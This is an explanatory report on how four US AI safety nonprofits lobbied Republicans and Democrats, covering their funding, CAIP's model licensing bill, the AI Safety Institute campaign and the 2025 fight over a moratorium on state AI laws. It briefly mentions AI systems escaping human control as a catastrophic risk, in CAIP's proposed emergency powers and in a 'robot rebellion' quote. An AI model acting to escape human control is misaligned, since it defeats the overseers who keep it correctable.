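# How four AI safety groups lobbied both parties in Washington

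## The four groups and what nonpartisan lobbying involves

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Encode and the Secure AI Project are US nonprofits that have lobbied lawmakers for safeguards on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. All four are concerned about catastrophic risk, the danger that AI causes mass harm, for example by helping someone make a bioweapon or by escaping human control. They have each sought allies among both Republicans and Democrats. They differ in what else they work on, how openly they talk about catastrophe, and how much of their time they spend in Washington.

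This kind of lobbying is new. *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, an early 2024 Politico article by Borderlon, reports that before late 2023, people worried that AI might threaten human survival tended to work through think tanks and paid fellowships in congressional offices. Then CAIP and the separate but similarly named Center for AI Safety each registered their first lobbyists. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and Congress was holding hearings on a technology that few of its members had thought about.

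### The organisations

CAIP had the narrowest brief, working only on Congress and only on catastrophic risk. Four volunteers with no political experience started it in June 2023, and it ran out of money and closed in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product-safety litigator, joined as legislative director and became executive director. The staff reached its full size of ten in January 2025, on a budget that Green-Lowe put at a bare minimum of $1.6 million a year. Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying filings, counted $483,720 in lobbying expenses between late 2023 and early 2025, all of it for in-house staff. By comparison, Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, with Microsoft, Meta and Google at the top of the list.

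ARI works on a much wider range of issues. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who ran a telehealth company for addiction treatment with his father, founded it in late 2023. Carson is president and Gastfriend is executive director. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), which accompanied the public launch the following March, divided the group's work into current harms (algorithmic bias, interference in elections), national security (export controls, competitiveness) and "emerging risks", threats that might grow unpredictably as AI improves. Catastrophic risk fits under the last heading, though the founders did not use the phrase. A former CAIP employee thought in 2025 that ARI had built the largest team in the field and wanted to be Washington's one-stop shop for AI policy.

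Encode is the oldest of the four. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020 as a youth group called Encode Justice, when she was 15 and at high school in San Jose, California. It first worked on surveillance and the use of AI in criminal justice. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice*, a critical profile from a conservative research centre, quotes the group's early description of algorithms as "tools of oppression". Encode now promises to make AI "work for the American people" and calls itself both pro-human and pro-AI. It lists bioweapons and loss of control among its concerns, alongside harm to children and the erosion of liberty. It lobbies both Congress and state legislatures. Revanur told Qureshi in a 2026 interview that the right approach to such an uncertain situation is "If you do everything, you will win." Encode has a staff of ten, seven of them in Washington, including the co-executive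 directors Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen.

The Secure AI Project works mainly in state legislatures and plays a much smaller part in Washington than the other three groups. Nick Beckstead, its co-founder and chief executive, was an early employee of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and later ran the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders financed. A California Assembly analysis lists the Secure AI Project and Encode among the three sponsors of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers. (In California, a bill's "sponsor" can be an outside organisation that promotes it, while its "author" is the legislator who carries it.) The group matters to events in Congress because a single federal statute could override the state laws it has helped to pass, which lawyers call preemption.

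ARI, CAIP and Encode AI Corporation were all set up as 501(c)(4) organizations, a category in the US tax code. congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists Encode's federal lobbying under that corporation's name. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without the limits that the law places on charities, and may do some election work. But donors cannot deduct their gifts, and many foundations and charitable accounts cannot give to such groups.

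### How a proposal moves through Congress

A lobbyist for a small nonprofit usually meets with a staffer rather than a senator. The staffer works for a member of Congress or a committee and may cover several subjects besides technology. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Junior staff will meet with almost anyone, because a polite half hour is less trouble for an office than a refusal. Advocates therefore look for better signs of interest, such as a second meeting, the presence of a legislative director (who runs a member's policy work), or a request for comments on a draft. CAIP had two lobbyists to cover 535 members and, by its own count, about 250 committees and subcommittees.

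Each new bill in Congress goes to a committee with authority over its subject. The chair, who comes from the majority party, largely controls whether it gets a hearing and a vote, and most bills go no further. A bill that survives needs a simple majority in the House of Representatives, but in the Senate it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate before a final vote. The 2024 elections gave Republicans 53 Senate seats, so an ordinary bill needed at least seven votes from the other side. This is one practical reason to court both parties, since a group with allies in only one has almost no way to get an ordinary bill through the Senate.

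Budget reconciliation is the main exception. It allows a budget bill to pass the Senate by simple majority, as long as its provisions affect spending or revenue more than incidentally. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, tried to use this procedure.

The annual defence bill, formally the National Defense Authorization Act, offers a different opening. It still needs votes from both parties, but Congress passes it every year, and members attach measures to it that would never reach the floor on their own. Encode claims credit for one such measure in the act for fiscal year 2025, which it calls "our provision". The measure made it US policy that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards and that a nuclear launch must require positive human action by the president. Statutes do not list the outside groups that supplied their wording,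 so the credit rests on Encode's word. For the following year, Encode says it secured language in a report on the Senate's defence spending bill directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritise work on AI reliability and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Such reports guide agencies but generally do not bind them the way statutes do, so this is a smaller win than the nuclear provision.

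### Three meanings of "nonpartisan"

"Nonpartisan" can describe a legal status, a way of working or a kind of policy, and people who argue about these groups often switch between these meanings.

Nonpartisan legal status guarantees little about how a group treats the two parties. The tax code bars charities from taking part in election campaigns, but a 501(c)(4) may back candidates as long as this is not its main activity, and it need not split its support evenly between the parties. CAIP endorsed two candidates for Congress. Public First Action, a newer 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, has ties to one political committee that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats and one that supports both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). This even-handedness is voluntary, since the law would have allowed Public First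 Action to support only one party.

Nonpartisan lobbying means hiring people from both parties, meeting with both, and looking for a Republican and a Democrat to introduce a bill together, so that neither party can dismiss it as the other's. CAIP's lobbying team came from both parties. Brian Waldrip had been legislative director to John Mica, a Republican congressman from Florida, and Kate Forscey had advised Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, on technology. It is less clear whether ARI hires from both parties. Neil Hill Global Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2025), which covers work for ARI from November 2025, lists two lobbyists, both former aides to Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. But that is only one contract, and organisations commonly retain one firm for its Democratic contacts and another for its Republican ones.

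In the strictest sense, a policy is nonpartisan when it isn't identified with either party. Sponsors from both parties are some evidence of this, but the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on them too heavily. It describes two rival alliances. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to curb the large technology companies and constrain the pace of AI development, while "pragmatic" members of both parties want faster adoption and American leadership. The think tank's choice of adjectives shows that it favors the second alliance. Still, if the division is real, a bill can have sponsors from both parties and represent only one side of a dispute within each party.

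Encode can meet one of these definitions of "nonpartisan" and struggle to meet another. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that several people on Encode's short staff list had worked for Democratic lawmakers or left-of-centre organisations, and that Revanur had once been an intern for Cori Bush, then a Democratic congresswoman. If that account is fair, Encode's hiring leans left, but this doesn't affect its legal status, and its partners include Republicans. In January 2026 it gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, who days later introduced an AI safety bill that Encode and the Secure AI Project supported. Republicans introduced similar bills in Nebraska and Tennessee, and the Trump administration tried to rein in all three states.

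The Examiner presented the hiring of lobbyists, the cheque and the bill that followed as a pattern of outside influence on conservative states. Public records establish the order of events but cannot show whether the money changed Fiefia's position or went to a legislator who already agreed. Billen replied that Encode works with policymakers "across both parties", and a spokesman for the Secure AI Project said that elected officials initiate much of their contact with the group because voters in those states overwhelmingly want guardrails on AI.

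### Who pays, and what critics make of it

The groups differ in how much they disclose about their funding. When Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) first came to public notice, Eric Gastfriend said he was paying for all of it himself (Matsakis 2023, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*). The launch announcement five months later described a group funded by individuals. Organizations now fund it too. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $3 million over two years. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists as donors Coefficient Giving, the Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action, as well as Brad and Julie Carson, Gastfriend and Caroline Mehl, and Steve Newman. ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and from outside the United States.

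Encode lists seven foundations and funds as funders, including the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Archewell Foundation. It refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at leading AI companies. The Secure AI Project does not publish its donors, according to the Washington Examiner. CAIP was funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and private donors. In 2024, some of those donors wrote six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls. A year later, Open Philanthropy and most of the other funders CAIP approached declined to fund it.

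Several of these people and organizations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good and that has made AI risk one of its main causes. Open Philanthropy's main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Gastfriend co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard, and Green-Lowe has considered himself part of the movement for 15 years. Reporters noticed these ties early, and Matsakis thought that the new Washington groups belonged to a single ideological tradition and that lawmakers would need to hear from people outside it.

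Critics in Borderlon's article made a harsher charge. They called the lobbying of CAIP and the Center for AI Safety a "well-funded smokescreen" and said that talk of extinction would raise barriers to small AI companies and distract Congress from lost jobs and discrimination. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and is now Encode's general counsel, answered that the risks were still neglected while the technology advanced rapidly. The accusation is hard to reconcile with CAIP's proposals for permits for high-risk systems, liability for severe harms and a government power to pause projects in an emergency, since a group trying to head off regulation would be unlikely to propose these. The concern about small companies is stronger, because a permit costs a large firm relatively less. The complaint about neglecting present harms never applied to ARI, which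 had included them in its founding plan.

Effective altruist donors had been accused in 2024 of shielding the AI industry from regulation, but by late 2025 they were being accused of promoting regulation against a Republican administration. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a paper on the donors' political giving. *The $43 Billion Machine* groups them with the founders, investors and employees of the AI company Anthropic, and alleges that their combined giving went almost entirely to Democrats.

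The donor links are real, and the groups disclose many of them. But the large totals are a poor guide to what the lobbyists had to spend. More than four fifths of the Bull Moose Project's $43 billion total consists of pledges for the future. Open Philanthropy's $3 million for ARI equals about one per cent of the $330 million that it had spent on the dangers of future AI by October 2023, by Matsakis's count. Still, donors' political loyalties could hurt groups seeking Republican votes, whatever the size of the grant.

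## First pitches to Congress, 2024 to spring 2025

Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House in the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025. ARI asked lawmakers to fund an existing federal testing body and make it permanent, while CAIP asked them to create a new agency that could stop a company from releasing an AI model.

### The campaign for the AI Safety Institute

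The US AI Safety Institute worked on voluntary standards and tests for advanced AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress had never passed a law establishing the institute, so a new administration could close it or change its purpose.

ARI's first request to Congress was for funding. In April 2024 it joined four other organisations in asking Congress to meet NIST's full budget request for AI work, and more than 80 signers backed them, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024). The signers listed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) included Microsoft, Palantir, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that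 AI could cause human extinction. In July, ARI asked for a statute in a letter to committee leaders that it wrote with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. The letter came from more than 45 organisations, according to Gastfriend (2024) in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*.

Both chambers had suitable bills with sponsors from both parties. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, led the Senate bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* names four cosponsors, Democrats Hickenlooper and Luján and Republicans Blackburn and Wicker. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, led the House bill. The Republican-run House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists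 ARI and CAIP as endorsers alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 21 October, ITI and ARI (2024), leading a coalition of more than 60, wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, asking them to agree on a final version before the session ended. They argued mainly that other countries were setting up safety institutes and that, without one of its own, the US would risk "letting other countries write the rules". The letter mentions safety several times but never catastrophe or loss of control. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Lockheed Martin signed it, as did CAIP and Encode.

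Companies risked little by signing. According to a Senate Commerce Committee summary, the Senate bill would have given NIST's director no new enforcement authority, so a developer could have ignored the institute's standards. For the safety groups, a permanent institute would at least have kept together staff who knew how to test advanced models.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called the measure "an easy, bipartisan step forward". The sponsors and committee votes were bipartisan, but Congress adjourned without passing either bill. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had also pressed for action that November, in a letter from twelve organisations. Its *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* (2024) describes the letter as a call to pass bipartisan AI bills that had already cleared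 committee. Green-Lowe later blamed the failure on an unusually slow Congress, distracted by wars, leadership struggles, the budget and a presidential election. That explanation is convenient for a lobbyist whose bills failed, and it omits any members who may have opposed them.

After Donald Trump returned to office, ARI adapted its argument. MacKenzie, writing for ARI, publicised a letter in which startup founders asked the new administration to support the institute, and Gastfriend described it as "squarely on the pro-innovation side". By July 2025, when *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) reviewed the administration's plans, the institute had survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety". It still had no statute of its own.

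### CAIP's model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) put its main request into model legislation, a complete draft bill that an outside group offers to lawmakers. It published the first version in April 2024, without a member of Congress to introduce it. CAIP's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a new federal agency, permits, monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and protection for whistleblowers.

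This version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through section by section in *RTFB*, sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. A developer whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 arithmetic operations would initially have no duties. Developers above that line would have to register their training plans and test the system every month for dangerous abilities. A "high-concern" system would need separate permits for hardware, training, deployment and possession of its weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Three judges, picked at random from a pool that the agency appointed, would score each application on the developer's safety plans, resources and reputation. Anyone who trained a system after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years.

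Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz thought that was overblown and agreed with most of the bill's core ideas, but he too disliked the scoring, because a company could follow every rule and still not be entitled to a permit. Officials could also use their discretion to shut out newcomers or someone they disliked, such as Elon Musk. He saw no way for a high-concern model with publicly downloadable weights to pass, because its developer could neither monitor its use nor shut it down. This guaranteed that supporters of open models would oppose the bill.

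CAIP published a second version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, a year later. Green-Lowe called it "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. It covered only general-purpose systems and exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Before releasing a covered model, the developer would hire independent auditors to certify that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A Frontier AI Administration would review the audit, could demand more safeguards, and would then grant or withhold a permit to deploy.

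Green-Lowe argued that making audits compulsory would give auditors more bargaining power. Some developers already invited outside evaluators, but these developers could limit them to an early version of the model, rush their work or decline an audit. He reasoned that if the government could block a release over a poor audit, auditors could insist on proper access and report what they found.

The rest of the bill covered dangers an audit might miss. The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and verify their customers' identities. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, and a team of government analysts would use such information to track who was building what. CAIP did not advocate a pause in AI development, but it wanted the government to be able to impose one. Green-Lowe pointed out that officials had no list of the country's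 data centres.

The bill would make model developers, makers of add-ons and users jointly liable for a catastrophe to which they had all contributed, so that a rich company could not shift the blame to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, and groups of people could sue if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Officials could step in at once if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control, with compensation for innocent parties. Green-Lowe estimated that the policies would cost the government about $60 million a year and the whole industry $1 billion.

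The new version went partway to meet Republican objections. It moved the first and most detailed check from a federal panel to private firms, and it replaced the tiers with a spending threshold that most companies would never approach. But a developer would still need a federal licence to release a model, and Obernolte, who then chaired the House's AI task force, had told Politico in 2024 that licensing frontier AI was "the wrong path". He was more open to audits. In July 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill requiring them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That was more than a year after CAIP ran out of money, and the bill's resemblance to CAIP's draft doesn't show that the draft had any influence.

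The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) changed its language for the new administration too. Its March 2025 submission on Trump's AI plan, *Response to OSTP RFI*, recommended "third-party national security audits" and called them the administration's "number one priority" on AI. But it also quoted a former OpenAI researcher's remark that extreme failures could look like "a robot rebellion", which other groups would probably have cut.

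In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) offered to help offices that found the whole bill too much by splitting off a part, working on a compromise or taking its name off the result. It also pointed to three "bite-sized" policies, on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning by frontier developers. *CAIP Proposes 2025 AI Action Plan* argued for the whistleblower measure on the grounds that federal law had specific protections for people who reported problems in meat safety, aviation and securities, but none for employees of AI companies.

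### An hour a year

CAIP's methods followed from how little time it thought staffers had. Green-Lowe imagined a hard-working one who puts in 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy, which leaves 500 hours for each. If one area, such as technology and telecoms, has 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours. If people are promoting 25 different AI proposals, each gets one hour:

3,000 ÷ 6 ÷ 20 ÷ 25 = 1

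Interruptions take up about half of that, leaving his 20 to 30 minutes. These numbers are guesses, and staffers don't divide up a working year so evenly. A staffer whose boss sits on the relevant committee may spend weeks on one bill and never open the rest. The estimate still explains why CAIP preferred telling a vivid anecdote in person to presenting a long paper.

Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings by May 2025. CAIP had reported about 80 by April 2024, so it held roughly 325 over the next 13 months, or about 75 a quarter. He also wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, for half an hour. Both statements can be true only if very few people were responsible for AI policy. Anyone CAIP met that often gave it two hours a year, well above the average he estimated.

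To meet new staffers, CAIP held happy hours and expert panels on subjects the staffers already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education. Its eight formal briefings reached more than 150 staffers. On 24 February 2025, teams from 14 universities set up demonstrations in a House office building. According to *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (Center for AI Policy, 2025), visitors tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments. The only member of Congress CAIP named as attending was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, who stayed for half an hour.

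CAIP also commented on other people's bills. Green-Lowe reported that three offices accepted its edits to draft legislation, but none of the bills passed. He said CAIP sought changes such as stronger powers for a safety office and financial independence for its officials. He would not name the offices because naming them would breach Washington's norms. Outsiders therefore cannot check what may have been CAIP's most direct influence on legislation, or tell which party was more willing to take its advice.

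### How Republicans and Democrats responded

Green-Lowe didn't break down the 406 meetings by party or distinguish Republicans from Democrats when describing how staffers reacted. Proposals to ban or pause research on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) met with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", he wrote. Proposals for mandatory audits brought "respectful interest", invitations to meet more senior staff and requests for comments on bills. His account suggests that CAIP had found roughly the strongest proposal that staffers would discuss, though it comes from a fundraising appeal.

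Endorsements are better evidence because lawmakers chose to publish them. The Center for AI Policy lists seven bills whose sponsors made its support public. For four of them, it names both a Democrat and a Republican. It credits the other three to Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, for a bill protecting AI whistleblowers; Obernolte, for the House bill on the AI Safety Institute; and Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat, for a bill on screening orders of synthetic DNA. The list names six Republicans and five Democrats, one of whom, Anna Eshoo, used to employ Kate Forscey.

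In May 2025, Green-Lowe had mentioned only three offices that quoted CAIP in press releases. The longer list may count other kinds of publication, and it includes at least one bill introduced later, Grassley's. Politicians in both parties were willing to be publicly associated with CAIP. But none of the seven bills would have let the government block a model, so the list is weak evidence of support for CAIP's main request.

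A proposal from four senators came closer. In December 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* to create an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. CAIP strongly endorsed the bill, though Green-Lowe thought it too narrow because it covered people using AI to make weapons of mass destruction but not AI that escapes control. Romney retired weeks later. CAIP also saw a result from one of its two election endorsements. Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask how they had followed up on their voluntary security commitments, in language that Green-Lowe said echoed CAIP's candidate questionnaire.

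Some of the lawmakers best informed about AI were becoming less worried. Lieu had said in 2023 that advanced AI left him "freaked out". A year later, as co-chair of the House task force, he told Politico that fear was not enough reason to legislate and that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. Obernolte said colleagues had become "much more realistic" and no longer expected an army of evil robots. Young thought that people who learned more about the models grew more comfortable with the steps the government had already taken. Politico linked the change to a lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. All three lawmakers nevertheless led bills to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. They had become less keen on the binding rules for frontier models that CAIP wanted, but were still willing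 to support the voluntary testing that ARI was promoting.

In California, Democrats split over SB 1047, a state bill on frontier AI that Encode co-sponsored. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or equally capable ones, a threshold that *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* put slightly above any model that existed at the time. The Democratic-majority legislature passed the bill. California's delegation in Congress then put political pressure on Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, according to Green-Lowe, who mentions this in passing and names nobody. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 over concerns that it was too broad and could stifle innovation, according to the National Law Review. He signed a narrower law, SB 53, the next year. Green-Lowe took the episode as a warning that Washington could defeat a state law without passing a federal one. It also shows that AI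 safety groups could not count on Democrats' support, even in a state Democrats controlled.

### Why CAIP ran out of money

In May 2025, Green-Lowe announced that CAIP had about $150,000 left, little more than a month's spending. Without new donations, it would lay off all its staff at the end of the month. Its funding had fallen by more than half from the year before. Several donors he had expected to support CAIP turned him down, and by his account none offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and some had heard that CAIP was a poor use of money.

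A former CAIP employee gave a less flattering explanation later that year, after talking to people who knew the funders. CAIP had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked skills it needed, including technical expertise. Restructuring only partly helped. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. The employee said "we don't really know" whether CAIP had made a difference.

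Funders also had doubts about advocacy in general. They worried that a clumsy group could take up policymakers' time that better groups needed, lock in a bad law, or make AI safety the cause of one party. Making it partisan would hurt every other group trying to work with both sides, so a funder might reasonably refuse to fund someone's lobbying even if it would have funded their research. The former employee accepted that these risks justified strict standards, but thought the funders' standards were too strict. The employee argued that AI would become a political issue whether or not safety groups took part, so funders should compare careful lobbying with leaving the lobbying to others. CAIP had built relationships in both parties to reduce the risk of partisanship. The seven endorsements are evidence of that effort, but they don't show whether CAIP's work made the issue more or less partisan.

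Green-Lowe placed more of the blame on the funders. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he argued that their staffs were dominated by academic researchers who undervalued political work, and that the funders judged applications too informally. By his count, the US had about 200 people researching AI governance and 56 advocating for it. Those figures show that more of the money had gone to research, but not whether CAIP deserved a larger share.

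One reader who worked in government relations replied to his appeal, saying the federal government would very likely try to override state AI laws within a year. The reader thought it was a bad time to break up a team with experience in Washington.

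## The fight over the ten-year moratorium, May to July 2025

The attempt to override state AI laws came in the same month as CAIP's appeal for money. On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by a single vote. One clause barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years, with a few exemptions. The clause covered existing and future laws, and the bill offered no federal rules to replace them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, announced on 3 June that she had not known the clause was in its 940 pages, according to Nguyen in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

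### The case for a pause

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a pause on state AI laws in May 2024. Supporters wanted to spare companies the cost of obeying a "patchwork" of state rules while Congress wrote a single national law. R Street's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* counts more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Supporters also argued that AI crosses state lines, that Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce, and that a patchwork of state rules would help China catch up.

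Bills are a poor measure of the burden, because most of them never become law. According to The Markup, Stanford researchers found that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016. For *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the newsletter Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for examples of state laws that contradict each other. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but gave no example of a company that could not obey two states at once. That answers the claim that the laws conflict, but not the complaint about cost, because a small company still has to pay someone to work out which definitions cover it.

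The lack of a federal replacement was harder to defend. Jay Obernolte, who had led the House bill on the AI Safety Institute, was one of the moratorium's main backers in the House. Yet he had told a conference in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing." Several of the companies that wanted relief from state laws had also asked for a national framework.

### From the House text to the Senate vote

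Because Republicans were using budget reconciliation, the ban had to qualify as a budget measure in the Senate. Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made it a condition of federal funding. His committee's text of 5 June added $500 million to BEAD, a federal programme that extends broadband to places with poor internet access. The commerce secretary could withhold this money from states that regulated AI models, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

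On 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that Cruz's version qualified. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who was lobbying against the measure for the Future of Life Institute, told Obsolete that he was shocked. Opponents then warned that the wording put at risk both the new $500 million and the $42.5 billion that Congress had already set aside for BEAD. The parliamentarian reopened her ruling on 26 June, and Cruz's side clarified that only states taking the new money would be bound. By Obsolete's reading, a state that took any of the new money would still risk its share of the $42.5 billion.

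Cruz's supporters often said they wanted to stop California and New York from writing rules for the whole country, but the broadband condition would have put more pressure on poorer, more rural states, many of them Republican. Montana and New York were due similar amounts from BEAD, but Montana's came to 22 per cent of its state budget and New York's to 0.3 per cent.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four defectors could remove the provision if every Democrat joined them. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed it. Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to copy a singer's voice without permission.

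On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws on subjects such as child online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The exemption applied only if those laws dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, concluded in a published analysis that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about, but Chilson thought the exemption made those laws more likely to survive. The office of Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, agreed with LawAI. Her staff pointed out in *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves applies only to AI, so a court could decide that it was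 not "generally applicable".

Blackburn withdrew from the deal at about eight on Monday evening. An hour later she and Cantwell filed an amendment whose operative text was "Strike section 40012." Susan Collins of Maine then signed on, becoming the opponents' fourth Republican. After four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The rest of the bill passed 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

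### What the safety groups did

On 21 May, before the House had voted, Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance sent congressional leaders a letter from 77 organisations, according to Common Sense Media (2025). Common Sense Media and Fairplay both campaign for children's safety online. By 28 June more than 140 organisations had signed, and Blackburn shared the letter that day with a statement about AI-generated sexual images of high school students. Encode AI (2025) also warned that states which accepted the new broadband money would put their share of the earlier funding at risk.

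ARI helped organise a second coalition, of more than 130 groups, which wrote to senators on 30 June about the compromise text. It also helped gather over 25,000 petitions from voters, according to MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*. On the Thursday before the vote, it held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers as the speakers. This was sensible because ARI had to persuade only a few Republican senators and could expect the Democrats to oppose Trump's bill anyway.

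Both groups helped to organise a June letter from 260 state legislators, at least one from each state. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent who signed. Such an even split suggests that the organisers recruited for balance. The letter therefore shows that many Republicans were willing to sign, but not that the two parties felt equally strongly.

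The Transparency Coalition, another organiser, credited five groups in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, but not the Secure AI Project or CAIP. The Secure AI Project had a lot at stake because the House text would have made SB 53, the California bill it co-sponsored, unenforceable. CAIP had run out of money and was closing.

The size of these coalitions is hard to judge because the same organisation could sign more than one letter. Demand Progress' *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* introduces another letter, from more than 140 unions, tech workers' groups and civil-society organisations. It had about as many signatories as Encode's but came from a separate coalition with a different emphasis.

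### What opponents told each party

Republican opponents talked most about states' power to protect their own people. In their letter to congressional leaders, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, praised Trump's bill and his "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up that power. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had a more practical complaint. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI harms and would not meet again for two years. Tennessee's musicians gave Blackburn a local reason to object. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, called the measure an "AI amnesty" for technology monopolies, which appealed to Republicans who believed social media companies had censored them.

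Democrats talked about consumer protection and holding companies accountable for harm. Cantwell's office listed laws against robocalls, election deepfakes and software that helps landlords set rents, as well as pending lawsuits accusing social media companies of addicting children. Cantwell called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids", after the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Demand Progress (2025) and its allies stressed AI's growing role in hiring, housing, healthcare and policing.

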